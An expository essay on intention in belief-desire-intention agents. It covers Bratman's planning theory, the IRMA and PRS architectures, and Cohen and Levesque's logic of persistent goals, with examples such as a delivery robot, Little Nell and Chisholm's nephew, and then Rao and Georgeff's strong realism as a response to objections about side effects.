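# Intention as Commitment in Belief-Desire-Intention Agents: Cohen and Levesque's Theory and the BOID Architecture

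## Bratman's theory of intention and the formal tools built on it

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is one described or built in terms of three kinds of state. Its beliefs are its information about the world, its desires are its motives, and its intentions are what it has decided to do. Rao and Georgeff (1995) call these its information, motivational and deliberative states. The idea goes back to the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argued in the 1980s that an intention is a state of mind in its own right. Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque formalized the idea in logic in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990). In 2001, the BOID architecture added a fourth attitude, obligation, and a procedure for resolving conflicts among the four. The underlying question, for machines as much as people, is what must be true of an agent for it to do something deliberately.

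### Why belief and desire seemed enough

A man raises his arm to signal for a cab. He wants to signal for one and believes that raising his arm will do it. On a standard view in philosophy, his action is intentional simply because it stands in the right relation, perhaps a causal one, to that desire and belief. Donald Davidson gave the view a well-known form in his essay "Actions, Reasons and Causes". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that talk of the intention with which someone acts redescribes the action and does not refer to any state or event in the agent. Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, a 1992 paper that summarises his own theory, calls the standard view a "glue theory", on which there are only desires, beliefs, actions and whatever holds them together.

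A traveller in a hotel who intends to fly back to San Francisco on Sunday has not acted yet, so there is no action to connect to her desires and beliefs. A defender of the view can reply that her intention is some compound of desire and belief, such as wanting to be home and expecting to take the plane. Davidson later likened such an intention to an interim report, a judgement of what it would be good to do given what one knows now. He saw no general reason to act on that judgement if it turned out to rest on a mistake.

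In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, Bratman (1987) asked what intentions about the future are for, since people could instead decide what to do when the time comes. One answer is that thinking takes time and effort, and the moment of action often leaves little room for it. By deciding on Wednesday, the traveller can use that day's thinking to guide what she does on Sunday. The other answer is that intentions help people coordinate with others and with themselves. The traveller's husband can arrange to meet her plane only if her intention to be on it is firmer than a desire that happens to be her strongest at the moment.

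Under both answers, an intention has to settle a question, which a desire does not do. The traveller may want to spend Sunday afternoon with an old friend and also to take a limo to the airport that afternoon. There is nothing wrong with wanting both, but it would be irrational to intend both while knowing that they clash.

An intention must also resist reconsideration. If she reconsidered the trip every hour, she would save no effort and her husband could not rely on her plan. So by default she treats the question as settled, but she has to think again if she comes to believe that she cannot fly on Sunday.

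Desire still matters in Bratman's theory, because he assumes that practical rationality is fundamentally about satisfying rational desires. An intention gives an agent what he calls a framework reason, which shapes the options she should consider. This reason has authority because agents with little time and much to coordinate do better, by their own desires, if they plan. Bratman accepts the odd-sounding consequence that an agent can reasonably carry out an intention she would reasonably have abandoned had she reconsidered it.

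The older view still has defenders. Sinhababu (2013), in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, argues that desire-belief pairs can account for facts about intention that Bratman and other critics had raised against the view. This dispute over what intentions consist of matters less to an agent's designer, who has to provide a state that settles questions and persists, whatever it is made of.

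### Three roles, and one trip

Bratman holds that plans are mostly partial. The traveller has decided to fly on Sunday evening but not how to reach the airport. Two demands govern how she completes her plan. Her plans must be consistent with one another and with her beliefs. They must also be means-end coherent, meaning that she must work out the necessary steps by the time she needs them. These demands give intentions their roles in further reasoning.

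Intentions *pose problems* for an agent to solve. Because she intends to take the flight, she has to work out how to get from the hotel to the airport. The question would be idle if she didn't intend to fly, but her intention lets her focus on it and ignore the other things she might think about.

*Screening options.* The afternoon limo would get her there, but she already plans to see her friend in the afternoon, so she can rule it out without comparing it with the other options. That leaves a cab and a bus, both after the visit. She chooses between them by weighing her desires and beliefs in the ordinary way, setting speed and convenience against cost. Her earlier intentions raised the question of how to get there and narrowed the options, but they don't determine which of the remaining ones she chooses.

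An intention guides an agent's efforts until she succeeds. Suppose a woman has decided to take a cab home and leaves her hotel at six o'clock to find one. If none comes, she notices that she is still outside the hotel and tries the bus. She could go back inside if she had intended only to wave at cabs, but she intended to get home, so she still has to find a way there.

Bratman describes the last of these roles differently in different places. In the 1992 summary, he writes that an intention normally controls conduct when its time comes, so that the agent at least tries to act. His 1988 paper with two computer scientists gives a different third role, in which plans influence the beliefs used in further reasoning, as when the traveller assumes that she will be in San Francisco on Monday and makes appointments accordingly. In the list that Cohen and Levesque took from him, the agent tracks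 whether its attempts succeed and tries again if they fail. Their version is the most demanding of the three. An agent could satisfy the 1992 wording by making one sincere attempt without ever checking the result.

### From philosophy to robots

Bratman, Cohen and several researchers from SRI International, a laboratory in Menlo Park, belonged to a research group on rational agency at Stanford's Center for the Study of Language and Information. Its members produced two designs for artificial agents.

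Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, began by noting that researchers on planning in artificial intelligence had methods for finding a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, while decision theorists had methods for choosing among alternatives already worked out. An agent needs both, but the world changes while it computes, so the longer it deliberates, the more likely it is that its starting assumptions no longer hold. Their design, IRMA (the Intelligent Resource-Bounded Machine Architecture), uses the agent's existing plans to keep deliberation short.

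IRMA has separate stores for beliefs, desires and intentions, with the intentions organised into plans. It also has a plan library of recipes, which describe which actions would bring about which effects. The agent knows how to carry out the recipes in the library, but it intends to carry out only the plans it has adopted.

1. A means-end reasoner looks at each incomplete plan and proposes ways to complete it. Separately, an opportunity analyser proposes options in response to changes in the environment, including ones that serve no existing plan.
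2. A compatibility filter compares each proposal with the plans already in place. Compatible options go on to deliberation.
3. A filter override runs alongside. It holds a list of conditions under which an incompatible option deserves a hearing anyway. If an option meets one of them, the intention that it conflicts with comes up for reconsideration.
4. Deliberation weighs the surviving options against one another, and the result becomes a new intention within the agent's plans.

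Step 2 helps only if filtering takes much less computation than deliberating. Bratman and colleagues suggest, for example, a filter that checks only whether two actions overlap in time or place, which a computer can do quickly for many cases. They also allow for imperfect filters. A "leaky" filter lets through some options that conflict with the agent's plans, and a "clogged" one blocks some that do not.

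Their example is Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie goes to fix a dead display and brings a replacement tube because she assumes the old one has burnt out. She arrives to find that someone has turned the contrast down. Turning it up is incompatible with her intention to fix the display by replacing the tube, so the filter would discard that option. But the saving is large enough to trigger the override, so she reconsiders and changes her plan. In another scenario, she finds a slightly different spare tube nearby. This does not trigger the override, and she uses the tube she brought.

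IRMA was a specification on paper, and its inventors ended with a list of procedures still to be devised. The Procedural Reasoning System (PRS) was a working program. *Reactive Reasoning and Planning* (Georgeff and Lansky, 1987) describes its use on Flakey, a mobile robot at SRI, with an imagined space station as the setting. PRS keeps a database of current beliefs, a set of goals and a collection of ready-made procedures. Each procedure has a condition that determines when it is relevant and a body that lists subgoals to achieve. An interpreter finds the procedures that fit the current beliefs and goals, chooses one and puts it on a stack of active procedures. Running that procedure produces new subgoals, for which the interpreter finds further procedures. Georgeff and Lansky regard the procedures on the stack as the system's intentions.

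To reach another room, for instance, Flakey first plans a rough route (to the end of the corridor, turn right, third room on the left) and works out the details of steering on the way. This is a partial plan in Bratman's sense. If a warning light shows a fault in one of the station's jets, the robot can break off and attend to it. In the trials, Flakey planned its path, left the room, followed the corridors, avoided obstacles and interrupted itself to diagnose the jet. The fault was simulated by a message typed at a keyboard, but the diagnosis followed real procedures for NASA's space shuttle. *Planning Agents*, a later work on agent design, counts PRS as the first implemented BDI architecture.

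### Three things called BDI

By the end of the 1990s "BDI" had several meanings, and people using the term could easily misunderstand one another. In *The Belief-Desire-Intention Model of Agency*, Georgeff, Pell and colleagues attribute the model's success to a philosophical theory, a number of implementations and a family of logics.

Bratman's philosophical theory concerns what makes planning rational for creatures like us. A critic can attack it by showing that desires and beliefs can play the role it gives to intentions, or that its norms are bad ones. The logics are formal languages for stating how an agent's attitudes relate to each other and change over time. They define what it is for an agent to have an intention, and are compatible with many different mechanisms inside the agent. Software such as PRS succeeds if it performs its task, for example getting a robot to a room, even if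 no one has proved a theorem about it.

Success in one of these senses does not guarantee success in the others. Georgeff points out that, in a computer, a belief may be just the value of a variable, and intentions may be a set of running processes that the system can interrupt. Martha Pollack, one of the inventors of IRMA, adds that PRS lets its programmer decide how the attitudes affect reasoning. The programmer can therefore write a PRS application whose "intentions" do not screen out conflicting options. So a component labelled "intentions" is weak evidence that an agent has intentions in Bratman's sense. One has to check whether the component does what he says intentions do.

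### Possible worlds and modal operators

The logics represent an agent's beliefs with a set of possible worlds, each a complete way that things might be. An agent with incomplete information cannot tell which world is the actual one, so the set contains every world it has not ruled out. The agent believes whatever is true in all of them.

For example, suppose that, for all the traveller knows, she might be in world b1 or b2, but no other.

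| | World b1 | World b2 |
|---|---|---|
| The flight leaves on Sunday evening | true | true |
| The airport bus is running | true | false |

The flight leaves on Sunday evening in both worlds, so she believes that it does. The bus runs only in b1, so she believes neither that it is running nor that it is not. The representation distinguishes having no opinion from believing the opposite. If she now reads a notice that the bus is out of service, she rules out b1 and believes that the bus is not running.

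Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, use an example of the same shape and give the general rule. Write B(w, t) for the set of worlds that the agent considers possible when it is in world w at time t. Then:

BEL(φ) is true in w at t if and only if φ is true at t in every world in B(w, t).

Here φ stands for any statement, and BEL is a modal operator. An operator is an expression that turns one statement into another, as "not" turns "the bus is running" into "the bus is not running". With "not", the truth of the new statement depends only on whether the original is true. BEL is called modal because whether the traveller believes the bus is running depends on other worlds, not just on whether it is actually running. Modal operators can also be nested, so BEL(BEL(φ)) means that the agent believes that it believes φ.

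Logicians represent motives in the same way. They add a second set of worlds, those in which things go as the agent has chosen, and GOAL(φ) is true when φ holds in every one of them. Rao and Georgeff require goals, but not desires, to be consistent. No world contains both the limo ride and the afternoon with the friend, so only an empty set of worlds can represent someone who aims at both.

Under this treatment, if φ is true in every world of a set, and ψ is true wherever φ is, then ψ is true in every world of the set. An agent therefore believes all the logical consequences of its beliefs, which no real agent does. The result is stranger for goals. If the traveller spends three hours in a cramped seat in every chosen world in which she flies home, then the cramped seat is one of her goals. Much of the technical work in these logics aims to prevent the same conclusion about intentions.

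The worlds must also have a future, because intentions concern what comes next. Cohen and Levesque make each world a single line of events that stretches without end into the past and the future. Rao and Georgeff make it a tree, with one past and many branches ahead, each a course of events open to the agent. This lets them represent ignorance and choice separately. Several worlds mean that the agent does not know how things stand, and several branches within a world mean that it has options. They compare this with a decision tree, where the branches at a chance node correspond to different worlds and the branches at a decision node to choices within one world. Further operators describe time. "Eventually φ" is true on a path if φ holds at some point along it. "Optional" means true on at least one path from the current moment, and "inevitable" means true on all of them. For example, it may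 be optional that the traveller eventually reaches the airport, and inevitable that the flight leaves on Sunday evening.

Rao and Georgeff give intention a separate operator, INTEND, with its own set of worlds, because they accept Bratman's claim that intention does not reduce to belief and desire. Cohen and Levesque instead define intention in terms of belief and goal, adding conditions on how long the agent keeps a goal and what may lead it to give the goal up.

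## How Cohen and Levesque define intention

Cohen and Levesque build their definition in stages, ending with a commitment to do something knowingly. They presented a short version at a conference in 1987 and the full theory in 1990. According to the survey page *Cohen and Levesque*, they first needed the theory as groundwork for a theory of speech acts, which are things people do by speaking, such as making a request. Creel (2005), whose thesis *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* restates and then amends the logic, adds that they meant it as a specification for designers, which a robot can meet without doing any modal logic itself.

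Most of the clauses are easiest to follow with one example, a delivery robot that has a parcel for Room 12.

### Events and time

Cohen and Levesque model a world as a single line of events, one at each time step. Part of one world might consist of picking up a parcel, rolling forward twice, and putting the parcel down. A statement such as "the parcel is in Room 12" is true at some points on the line and false at others.

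HAPPENS(a) is true at a point if the action a comes next, and DONE(a) is true if a has just finished. Either can also name the agent, so DONE(x, a) means that x has just done a. The compound action "a; b" is a followed by b. The language also allows repetition, so "roll forward until at Room 12" is one action however many rolls it takes. The test "p?" takes no time and succeeds only if p is true at that point. HAPPENS(a; p?) therefore means that a comes next and p is true when a ends.

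Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990) warn in *On Acting Together* that an agent can pass a test without knowing it. If the corridor light happens to be red when the robot sets off, the robot has done "the light is red?; roll forward", even if it has no camera. So the definition has to mention belief explicitly wherever the agent has to know something.

Three abbreviations cover the future:

```
◇p        =  ∃e HAPPENS(e; p?)     eventually p
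□p        =  ¬◇¬p                  p from now on
LATER(p)  =  ¬p ∧ ◇p               not p now, but p at some time to come
```

The first line means that p is true after some sequence of events e. The sequence may be empty, so "eventually the parcel is in Room 12" is true even if the parcel is already there. LATER excludes that case, because nobody sets out to achieve something that is already true.

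### Belief and choice

BEL now takes the agent as its first argument, so BEL(x, p) means that x believes p. Cohen and Levesque require an agent's beliefs to be consistent. They also assume that if an agent believes p, it believes that it does, and if it does not believe p, it believes that it does not.

Cohen and Levesque represent choice with the GOAL operator, which covers whatever holds in all the agent's chosen worlds, and they require at least one such world. *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* (Creel, Menzel and Ioerger, 2007), which grew out of the thesis, renames the operator CHOOSE and notes that this makes no difference to the logic. The new name is clearer because the operator stands for what the agent has settled on, not everything it would like.

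One condition, realism, requires every world the agent chooses to be one it believes possible. If the robot believes that the lift will stay broken all day, it cannot choose a future in which it takes the lift this morning.

Realism has a consequence that sounds wrong at first:

```
BEL(x, p) → CHOOSE(x, p)
```

If the robot believes that it will rain this afternoon, then it "chooses" that it will rain, because it chooses among complete futures and believes that all of them include rain. The rain is not a goal in the ordinary sense, so the later stages of the definition have to separate what the agent aims for from what merely comes with it.

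### From a goal to a commitment

An achievement goal is a choice that something now believed false should become true:

```
A-GOAL(x, p)  =  CHOOSE(x, LATER(p)) ∧ BEL(x, ¬p)
```

This excludes goals of keeping things as they are, such as keeping a dry parcel dry, but it is still too broad. A robot that gives up on delivering the parcel to Room 12 as soon as a cleaning job comes along had an achievement goal until that moment, yet the parcel was not delivered.

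To exclude that robot, Cohen and Levesque need a way to say that one thing comes before another:

```
BEFORE(p, q)  =  for every c:  HAPPENS(c; q?) → ∃a (a ≤ c ∧ HAPPENS(a; p?))
```

Here "a ≤ c" means that a is an opening stretch of c, possibly all of it. In words, if q ever becomes true, p has become true by then. With this they define the persistent goal, which is their account of commitment:

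```
P-GOAL(x, p)  =  CHOOSE(x, LATER(p))
                 ∧ BEL(x, ¬p)
                 ∧ BEFORE( BEL(x, p) ∨ BEL(x, □¬p),  ¬CHOOSE(x, LATER(p)) )
```

The first two lines repeat the achievement goal. The third adds that x will not stop choosing p until it believes either that p is true or that p will never be true, so boredom, forgetfulness or a better option is not enough for x to drop p.

The third line concerns what x will do, so the robot's state at nine does not determine whether it has a persistent goal then. If it abandons the parcel for the cleaning job at ten past, it did not have a persistent goal at nine. Creel observes that an agent may misjudge its own commitments because it need not be aware of the BEFORE clause. A designer who wants a committed robot has to guarantee something about how the robot will revise its choices, which its beliefs and choices at a single moment cannot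 show.

Once the robot believes that the parcel has arrived or never will, it has to drop the goal of delivering the parcel. If the robot believes the parcel is already in Room 12, then by realism the parcel is there in every future it chooses, so it cannot choose futures in which the parcel is not there yet. If the robot believes the parcel will never arrive, then no future it believes possible includes delivery, so it cannot choose one that does.

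Persistent goals also don't combine the way ordinary statements do. The robot can be committed to the parcel being in Room 12 with a signature on the form without being committed to getting the signature, because it believes it already has one. An agent with separate commitments to two conditions need not be committed to having both at once, since one may lapse before the other comes about. But no agent can have p and not-p as persistent goals at the same time, because it would have to believe that both are currently false, and its beliefs are consistent.

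Cohen and Levesque use the persistent goal to prove a theorem that links commitment to results. They assume that agents do not pursue any goal for ever, so the robot eventually drops this one. By the BEFORE clause, it must first have believed either that the parcel had arrived or that it never would. If it never came to believe that delivery was impossible, it must have believed that the parcel had arrived. If it is also competent about the matter, meaning that it believes the parcel has arrived only when it has, then the parcel did arrive. No step in this argument involves the robot doing anything, and Munindar Singh later made this his first objection to the theory.

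### Why expecting success must not end the goal

In 1982 the artificial intelligence researcher Drew McDermott described a planning program, called Dudley, that gets stuck. Little Nell is tied to the railway tracks and a train is coming. Dudley works out that the train will crush her, so he forms a plan to pull her clear. Because he believes the plan will succeed, he now believes that Nell will not be crushed. He therefore no longer has a reason for the plan and deletes it. Without the plan Nell is in danger again, so Dudley forms it again, and the cycle repeats as the train approaches.

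Dropping a plan that has lost its purpose is normally sensible, and so is expecting one's plans to work. The puzzle is that a rational planner seems to need both habits, yet together they stop Dudley from acting.

The persistent goal removes the difficulty by distinguishing what is true now from what will be true later. Let p be "Nell is off the tracks". Dudley may stop when he believes p, that she is off the tracks *now*, but not merely because he believes ◇p, that she will be. Under realism, being certain that he will save her supports keeping the goal, because she is then saved in every future he believes possible, and so in every future he chooses.

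### Fanatical and relativised commitment

An agent with a persistent goal will pursue it even when the reason for it no longer holds. Levesque and colleagues call such an agent "fanatically" committed. If someone in Room 12 cancels the order while the robot is on its way, the robot must carry on, because it has learnt neither that the parcel has arrived nor that it can't arrive.

Cohen and Levesque therefore add a place for a background reason, q, and one more way out:

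```
P-R-GOAL(x, p, q)  =  CHOOSE(x, LATER(p))
                      ∧ BEL(x, ¬p)
                      ∧ BEFORE( BEL(x, p) ∨ BEL(x, □¬p) ∨ BEL(x, ¬q),  ¬CHOOSE(x, LATER(p)) )
```

Let q be "Room 12 is still waiting for the parcel". The robot may now give up the delivery if it comes to believe that q is false, but it doesn't have to. Unlike achieving the goal, losing the reason for it still leaves the robot able to choose futures that include a delivery. If the robot merely becomes unsure whether Room 12 is waiting, it must keep going, because the formula requires the belief that q is false.

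An agent always knows which goals it has, so when the reason for a commitment is one of its own goals, the agent cannot doubt that reason without disbelieving it. Levesque and colleagues use such reasons to tie a subgoal to the goal it serves. The robot wants the parcel to be in Room 12. Relative to that goal, it is committed to someone carrying the parcel there; relative to that commitment, to carrying it there itself; and relative to that, to doing so knowingly. If a goal higher in this chain is achieved some other way, the robot can drop the goals below it. Levesque and colleagues concede that a changing set of priorities, in which a more important goal can displace a lesser one, would work better.

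The reason can also concern another agent. For example, one agent may commit to helping another only as long as it believes the other still intends to do the job. Cohen and Levesque offer this as a preliminary account of commitments between people.

A badly chosen reason can bring back the Little Nell problem. If Dudley commits to saving Nell relative to the reason "Nell is going to be crushed", he may abandon her once he trusts his plan, because he then believes the reason is false. The reason should be something he still believes when he expects to succeed, such as "the train is coming".

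*On Acting Together* also changes the formula slightly. The agent must keep choosing ◇p instead of the 1990 definition's LATER(p). The difference matters when the agent no longer knows whether p is true. Suppose the robot leaves the parcel with a caretaker and no longer knows whether it has reached Room 12. Under the 1990 formula, the robot must keep choosing only futures in which the parcel has not arrived yet, which is odd because it may already be there. With ◇p, the robot chooses futures in which the parcel is already there or will be.

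### Intending to do something

Persistent goals can concern things the agent does not control. At midnight the robot believes that it is dark and that it will later be light. By realism, it chooses futures in which it will be light, and if it keeps believing this until dawn, daylight is one of its persistent goals. But the robot plainly does not intend the sunrise, because an intention has to be about something the agent itself does.

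Defining an intention to do a as a persistent goal of having done a is too weak, because an agent could satisfy it by accident. Suppose the robot is committed to having rung the bell of Room 12, and its arm strikes the button as it turns round in the corridor. Its commitment is now satisfied, though it did not ring the bell deliberately. Under this definition, an agent could even plan to rely on such accidents. Levesque and colleagues describe an agent that would "blunder about at random", checking now and then whether it had happened to do the right thing.

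The definition of intending an action excludes this by putting a belief in front of the act:

```
INTEND1(x, a)  =  P-GOAL(x, DONE(x, BEL(x, HAPPENS(x, a))?; a))
```

In words, x is committed to having done a immediately after believing that it was about to do a. When the robot's arm struck the bell, the robot did not believe that it was about to ring it. Cohen and Levesque assume that an agent always has an opinion about whether a given basic action of its own comes next, so the robot believed that it was not about to ring the bell. The ringing therefore does not fulfill the commitment, and the robot is still committed to ringing the bell on purpose.

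The belief is part of what the robot is committed to. At nine o'clock, it is committed to reaching a state in which it believes it is about to make a delivery and then makes it. It need not have that belief yet.

An agent that believes only at the start that it is about to do a long action can still complete it by luck. Suppose the robot sets off for Room 12, loses its bearings and puts the parcel down in what it takes for a cupboard but is actually Room 12. This satisfies INTEND1, because the robot believed at the outset that it was about to carry the parcel there and then did so. *On Acting Together* requires the agent to believe *throughout* that it is doing the action, which the lost robot did not. Levesque and colleagues describe this stricter version as a commitment to do the action "deliberately".

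### Intending a result, and the nephew

People often intend a result, such as being home by six or being rich, before they know how to achieve it. Cohen and Levesque give a further definition, INTEND2, for these cases, and they designed it to handle a story by the philosopher Roderick Chisholm.

A nephew intends to kill his uncle and sets off by car for his uncle's house. The thought of what he is about to do agitates him so much that he drives badly and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. The nephew wanted his uncle dead and his intention helped to cause the death, but he didn't kill his uncle intentionally.

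A commitment to doing *something* that ends with the uncle dead would be satisfied by the crash. So would a commitment that adds the belief from INTEND1, because when the nephew starts the car he does believe that he is about to do something that will kill his uncle. He is just wrong about what it will be. The definition therefore needs a link between what the agent had in mind and what it actually did:

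```
INTEND2(x, p)  =  P-GOAL(x, ∃e DONE(x, [ EXPECTS(x, p) ∧ OPEN(x, e, p) ]?; e; p?))
```

The two conditions in square brackets are shorthand for a belief and a limit on the agent's choices:

```
EXPECTS(x, p)   =  BEL(x, ∃e′ HAPPENS(x, e′; p?))
OPEN(x, e, p)   =  ¬CHOOSE(x, ¬HAPPENS(x, e; p?))
```

In the formula, e′ stands for whatever the agent expects to do and e for what it actually does. The agent x is committed to having done some sequence of events e that ended with p true. Just before starting e, x must have believed that it was about to do some e′ that would bring about p. Its choices must also not have ruled out that e would bring about p.

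For the nephew, e is starting the car, driving along the road and hitting a man. He believes that his uncle is at home, so he does not run his uncle over on the way in any future he considers possible. By realism, the same is true of every future he has chosen: e does not happen with his uncle's death as the result. The extra clause forbids this, so the nephew has not done what he intended, even though his uncle is dead.

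The agent has to believe that some sequence e′ will work, but it need not know which one. Cohen and Levesque assume that agents always have an opinion about their own next basic action, so the agent knows its first step even if the rest is open. This fits Bratman's view that plans are mostly partial. The robot can believe that it is about to get the parcel to Room 12, know that it will begin by rolling forward, and leave the choice between lift and ramp for later.

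The clause compares what happened with what the agent had chosen, but not how the choice led to the outcome. Suppose the nephew arrives safely and fires at his uncle but misses, and the uncle dies of fright. The nephew had chosen to drive there and fire, with his uncle's death to follow, so the definition counts the death as intended. Many people would hesitate to call it that. The logic cannot distinguish this death from one caused by the bullet because, as Creel notes, its semantics contains no causal links between actions and conditions. It records only which conditions hold after which events.

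Taken strictly, the formula has another flaw because it doesn't require p to be false when e begins. After the crash, once the nephew knows whom he has hit, he believes that his uncle will be dead after whatever he does next, so walking home would satisfy the formula. Adding that requirement would fix the flaw.

### The robot's morning

Let a be the action "move until at Room 12, then put the parcel down". The robot can begin this action wherever it is with the parcel. At nine o'clock it considers three kinds of future possible: it delivers the parcel by the lift, it delivers it by the ramp, or it never delivers it. It intends to do a. The table follows a robot that carries on to the end. The last two columns show whether the robot may stop if its commitment is absolute, and if its commitment is relative to the reason "Room 12 is still waiting for the parcel".

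| Time | Event | Futures believed possible | Futures chosen | May stop, absolute? | May stop, relativised? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | It picks up the parcel | lift, ramp, never | lift, ramp | no | no |
| 9:05 | It finds the lift out of order | ramp, never | ramp | no | no |
| 9:10 | A cleaning job comes in | ramp, never | ramp | no | no |
| 9:15 | Room 12 cancels the order | ramp, never | ramp | no | yes |
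| 9:20 | It reaches the open door | ramp | ramp | no | yes |
| 9:21 | It puts the parcel down | delivered | delivered | intention fulfilled | intention fulfilled |

At 9:05 the robot loses one way of delivering the parcel but keeps the goal, so it shifts its choice to the futures that remain. The cleaning job changes nothing because it doesn't affect whether the robot can deliver. If the robot went off to clean, that would show that at nine it had not intended to deliver the parcel. At 9:15 the absolutely committed robot carries the unwanted parcel up the ramp, while the other robot is free to turn back.

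At the door, the robot becomes sure for the first time that it is about to complete the delivery. The delivery counts as intended only if the robot has this belief. As with Dudley and Nell, the robot stays committed to the last step even though it is sure it will complete it.

If the robot learns at 9:12 that builders have permanently walled up Room 12, it believes that it will never deliver the parcel, and either kind of commitment ends at once. If instead a caretaker takes the parcel and carries it in, the parcel is where it should be, but the robot has not done what it intended. With an absolute commitment, the robot would have to get the parcel back and carry it in itself, as long as it thought it might still manage to. With a relativised commitment, it can stop once it sees that nobody in Room 12 is still waiting for the parcel.

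### Seven things an intention should do

Following Bratman, Cohen and Levesque list seven properties that a theory of intention should account for. Some follow from their definition alone, while others require further assumptions.

1. *Intentions pose problems that the agent must solve.* In the words of lecture slides by Wooldridge, Parsons and colleagues (2017), we would expect an agent with an intention "to devote resources to deciding how" to carry it out. Under the definition, the robot can't fulfil its intention until it believes that it is about to act, and to believe that, it has to settle on at least a first step. So it needs to find a means. But no clause obliges it to start looking by any particular time.

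2. *Intentions screen out other intentions that conflict with them.* If the robot intends two actions, then it does both in every future it chooses. If it believes that it can never do both, then no such future is possible by its lights, and realism leaves it with nothing to choose. It can't hold both intentions. Since it must not drop the one it already has, the newcomer gives way. This matches what the filter in IRMA was for, although the logic requires only that the conflict never arise and offers no quick way of detecting one.

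3. *Agents keep track of whether they have succeeded, and are inclined to try again if they fail.* Suppose the robot tries the ramp and slides back down. Cohen and Levesque assume that agents are right about which basic actions they have just done, so it knows that it has not put the parcel down in Room 12. It doesn't believe that it never will. Neither condition for dropping the goal holds, so it still chooses a future in which it delivers the parcel.

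4. *Agents believe that what they intend is possible.* There is at least one future that the robot chooses, and the robot delivers the parcel in it. By realism, the robot believes that this future is possible.

5. *Agents do not believe that they will fail to do what they intend.* This follows from the same argument. In fact the logic cannot tell this property from the previous one, because in it "possible" means only "not ruled out by the agent's beliefs". Each world has a single future, so there is no way to represent an option that is open to the robot but that it is sure it won't take. Rao and Georgeff's branching worlds do allow that.

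6. *Under certain circumstances, agents believe that they will do what they intend.* The circumstances are those of the theorem about persistence and results. Suppose the robot believes that it is committed, that it will not mistakenly think it has succeeded, and that it won't come to believe success impossible before it stops. It follows that it will succeed, and agents in this logic believe whatever follows from their beliefs. Without such confidence in itself, the robot can intend to deliver the parcel and still be unsure that it will.

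7. *Agents need not intend every side effect they expect.* Suppose the robot believes that its wheels will mark the floor. By realism it must choose futures with marks in them. But if it learns on the way that the floor may be too hard to mark, it can stop choosing the marks and keep the delivery, so it was never committed to them. Cohen and Levesque admit that this does not deal with every case. It fails, for instance, when an agent never stops believing that the side effect must follow.

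## Objections to the definition and repairs

A patient intends to have a tooth filled and is certain that it will hurt, but she does not intend the pain. She doesn't look for ways to be hurt, she will accept an injection that numbs her jaw, and she won't ask the dentist to try again if the drilling is painless. So the pain has none of the roles that Bratman gives to an intention. It is a side effect, an expected but unintended consequence of her action.

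Cohen and Levesque (1990) offer the principles in *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment* both as specifications for artificial agents and as an approximate theory of human action. Their definition should therefore fit both the patient and the delivery robot.

### The patient who never changes her mind

Let f be "she is having a tooth filled" and p be "she is in pain".

```
BEL(x, □(f → p))        she believes that fillings always hurt
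CHOOSE(x, □(f → p))     by realism
CHOOSE(x, ◇f)           she has chosen to have a filling
CHOOSE(x, ◇p)           so every future she chooses contains pain
```

Cohen and Levesque accept the last line but deny that she intends the pain, for the same reason that the robot need not intend to mark the floor. If she hears on Tuesday about a new anaesthetic and stops believing that fillings always hurt, she can choose a painless filling, so the pain was not a persistent goal on Monday.

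Konolige and Pollack (1993), in *A Representationalist Theory of Intention*, reply that this defence fails for an agent that never changes the belief. Rao and Georgeff had made the same point two years earlier. Suppose the patient remains sure until her appointment on Friday that fillings hurt. Every future she chooses until then contains a filling, and therefore pain. She believes she is not in pain yet, and she keeps choosing the pain until she feels it, so the pain meets every clause in the definition of a persistent goal. INTEND2 also requires her to expect to do something that ends in a filling, but then she also expects to do something that ends in pain.

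Creel's table of the properties of persistent goals includes one that seems to help Cohen and Levesque. An agent can be committed to f, and always believe that f brings p, without being committed to p. This is correct, but the cases in which it happens are odd. Suppose f is having a tooth filled and p is being in pain. One case is a patient who already has toothache, since nobody can have an achievement goal that she believes is already true. Another is a patient who learns on Thursday that her tooth cannot be saved. She gives up the filling as impossible, and the pain with it, although she does not believe that she will never be in pain again. By the definition, she was not committed to the pain. Yet until Thursday, her state of mind may have been the same as that of a patient whose filling went ahead. Whether a patient intended the pain on Monday would then depend on whether the dentist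 could fill her tooth on Friday.

Some side effects follow by logic alone, and the patient cannot stop believing in those because agents in this logic believe every logical truth. For example, if the dentist has filled a tooth, then he has filled it or pulled it. Suppose the patient is committed to having the tooth filled and believes that the dentist has neither filled nor pulled it. She then chooses only futures in which he fills it or pulls it, so she is committed to that as well. If he pulls the tooth by mistake, he fulfills this second commitment.

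This kind of closure is an idealisation for belief, since an agent may come closer to believing all the consequences of its beliefs the longer it thinks. Intention is different, because the patient would not intend to have her tooth filled or pulled no matter how carefully she thought about it.

### Worlds in which the filling does not hurt

Rao and Georgeff give intention its own operator and reverse the realism condition that causes the trouble. Their worlds branch, and a sub-world is one of these worlds with some branches removed and the rest unchanged. Under their condition, which they call strong realism, every world the agent believes possible must have a sub-world among the agent's goal worlds, and every goal world must have a sub-world among the agent's intended worlds. In moving from belief to goal to intention, the agent removes courses of events that it does not want to follow.

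This still allows the agent to have further goal worlds that are not part of any world it believes possible. The patient has one of these:

| World | Course of events | Filling? | Pain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| b, which she believes possible | go to the dentist | yes | yes |
| b, on its other branch | stay at home | no | no |
| g1, a sub-world of b | go to the dentist | yes | yes |
| g2, not part of any world she believes possible | go to the dentist | yes | no |

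Let g1 and g2 also be her intended worlds. She intends whatever is inevitable in both, which includes the filling but not the pain. This holds however long she believes that fillings hurt. She can still use that belief, for instance to decide to take a strong painkiller with her. Cohen and Levesque's robot ended up with the dawn as a persistent goal. To avoid this in the same way, Rao and Georgeff need only give the robot a goal world in which the sun does not rise.

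A goal has to hold in every goal world, so world g2 alone does not let the patient aim at something she believes impossible. A painless filling is available in g2 but not in g1, and having that option is therefore not one of her goals.

But strong realism permits a patient like this one without requiring her to be this way. If g2 were missing, she would intend the pain, and the theory has no rule for deciding whether to include g2. A modeller includes it because the patient does not intend the pain, so g2 represents that fact without explaining it.

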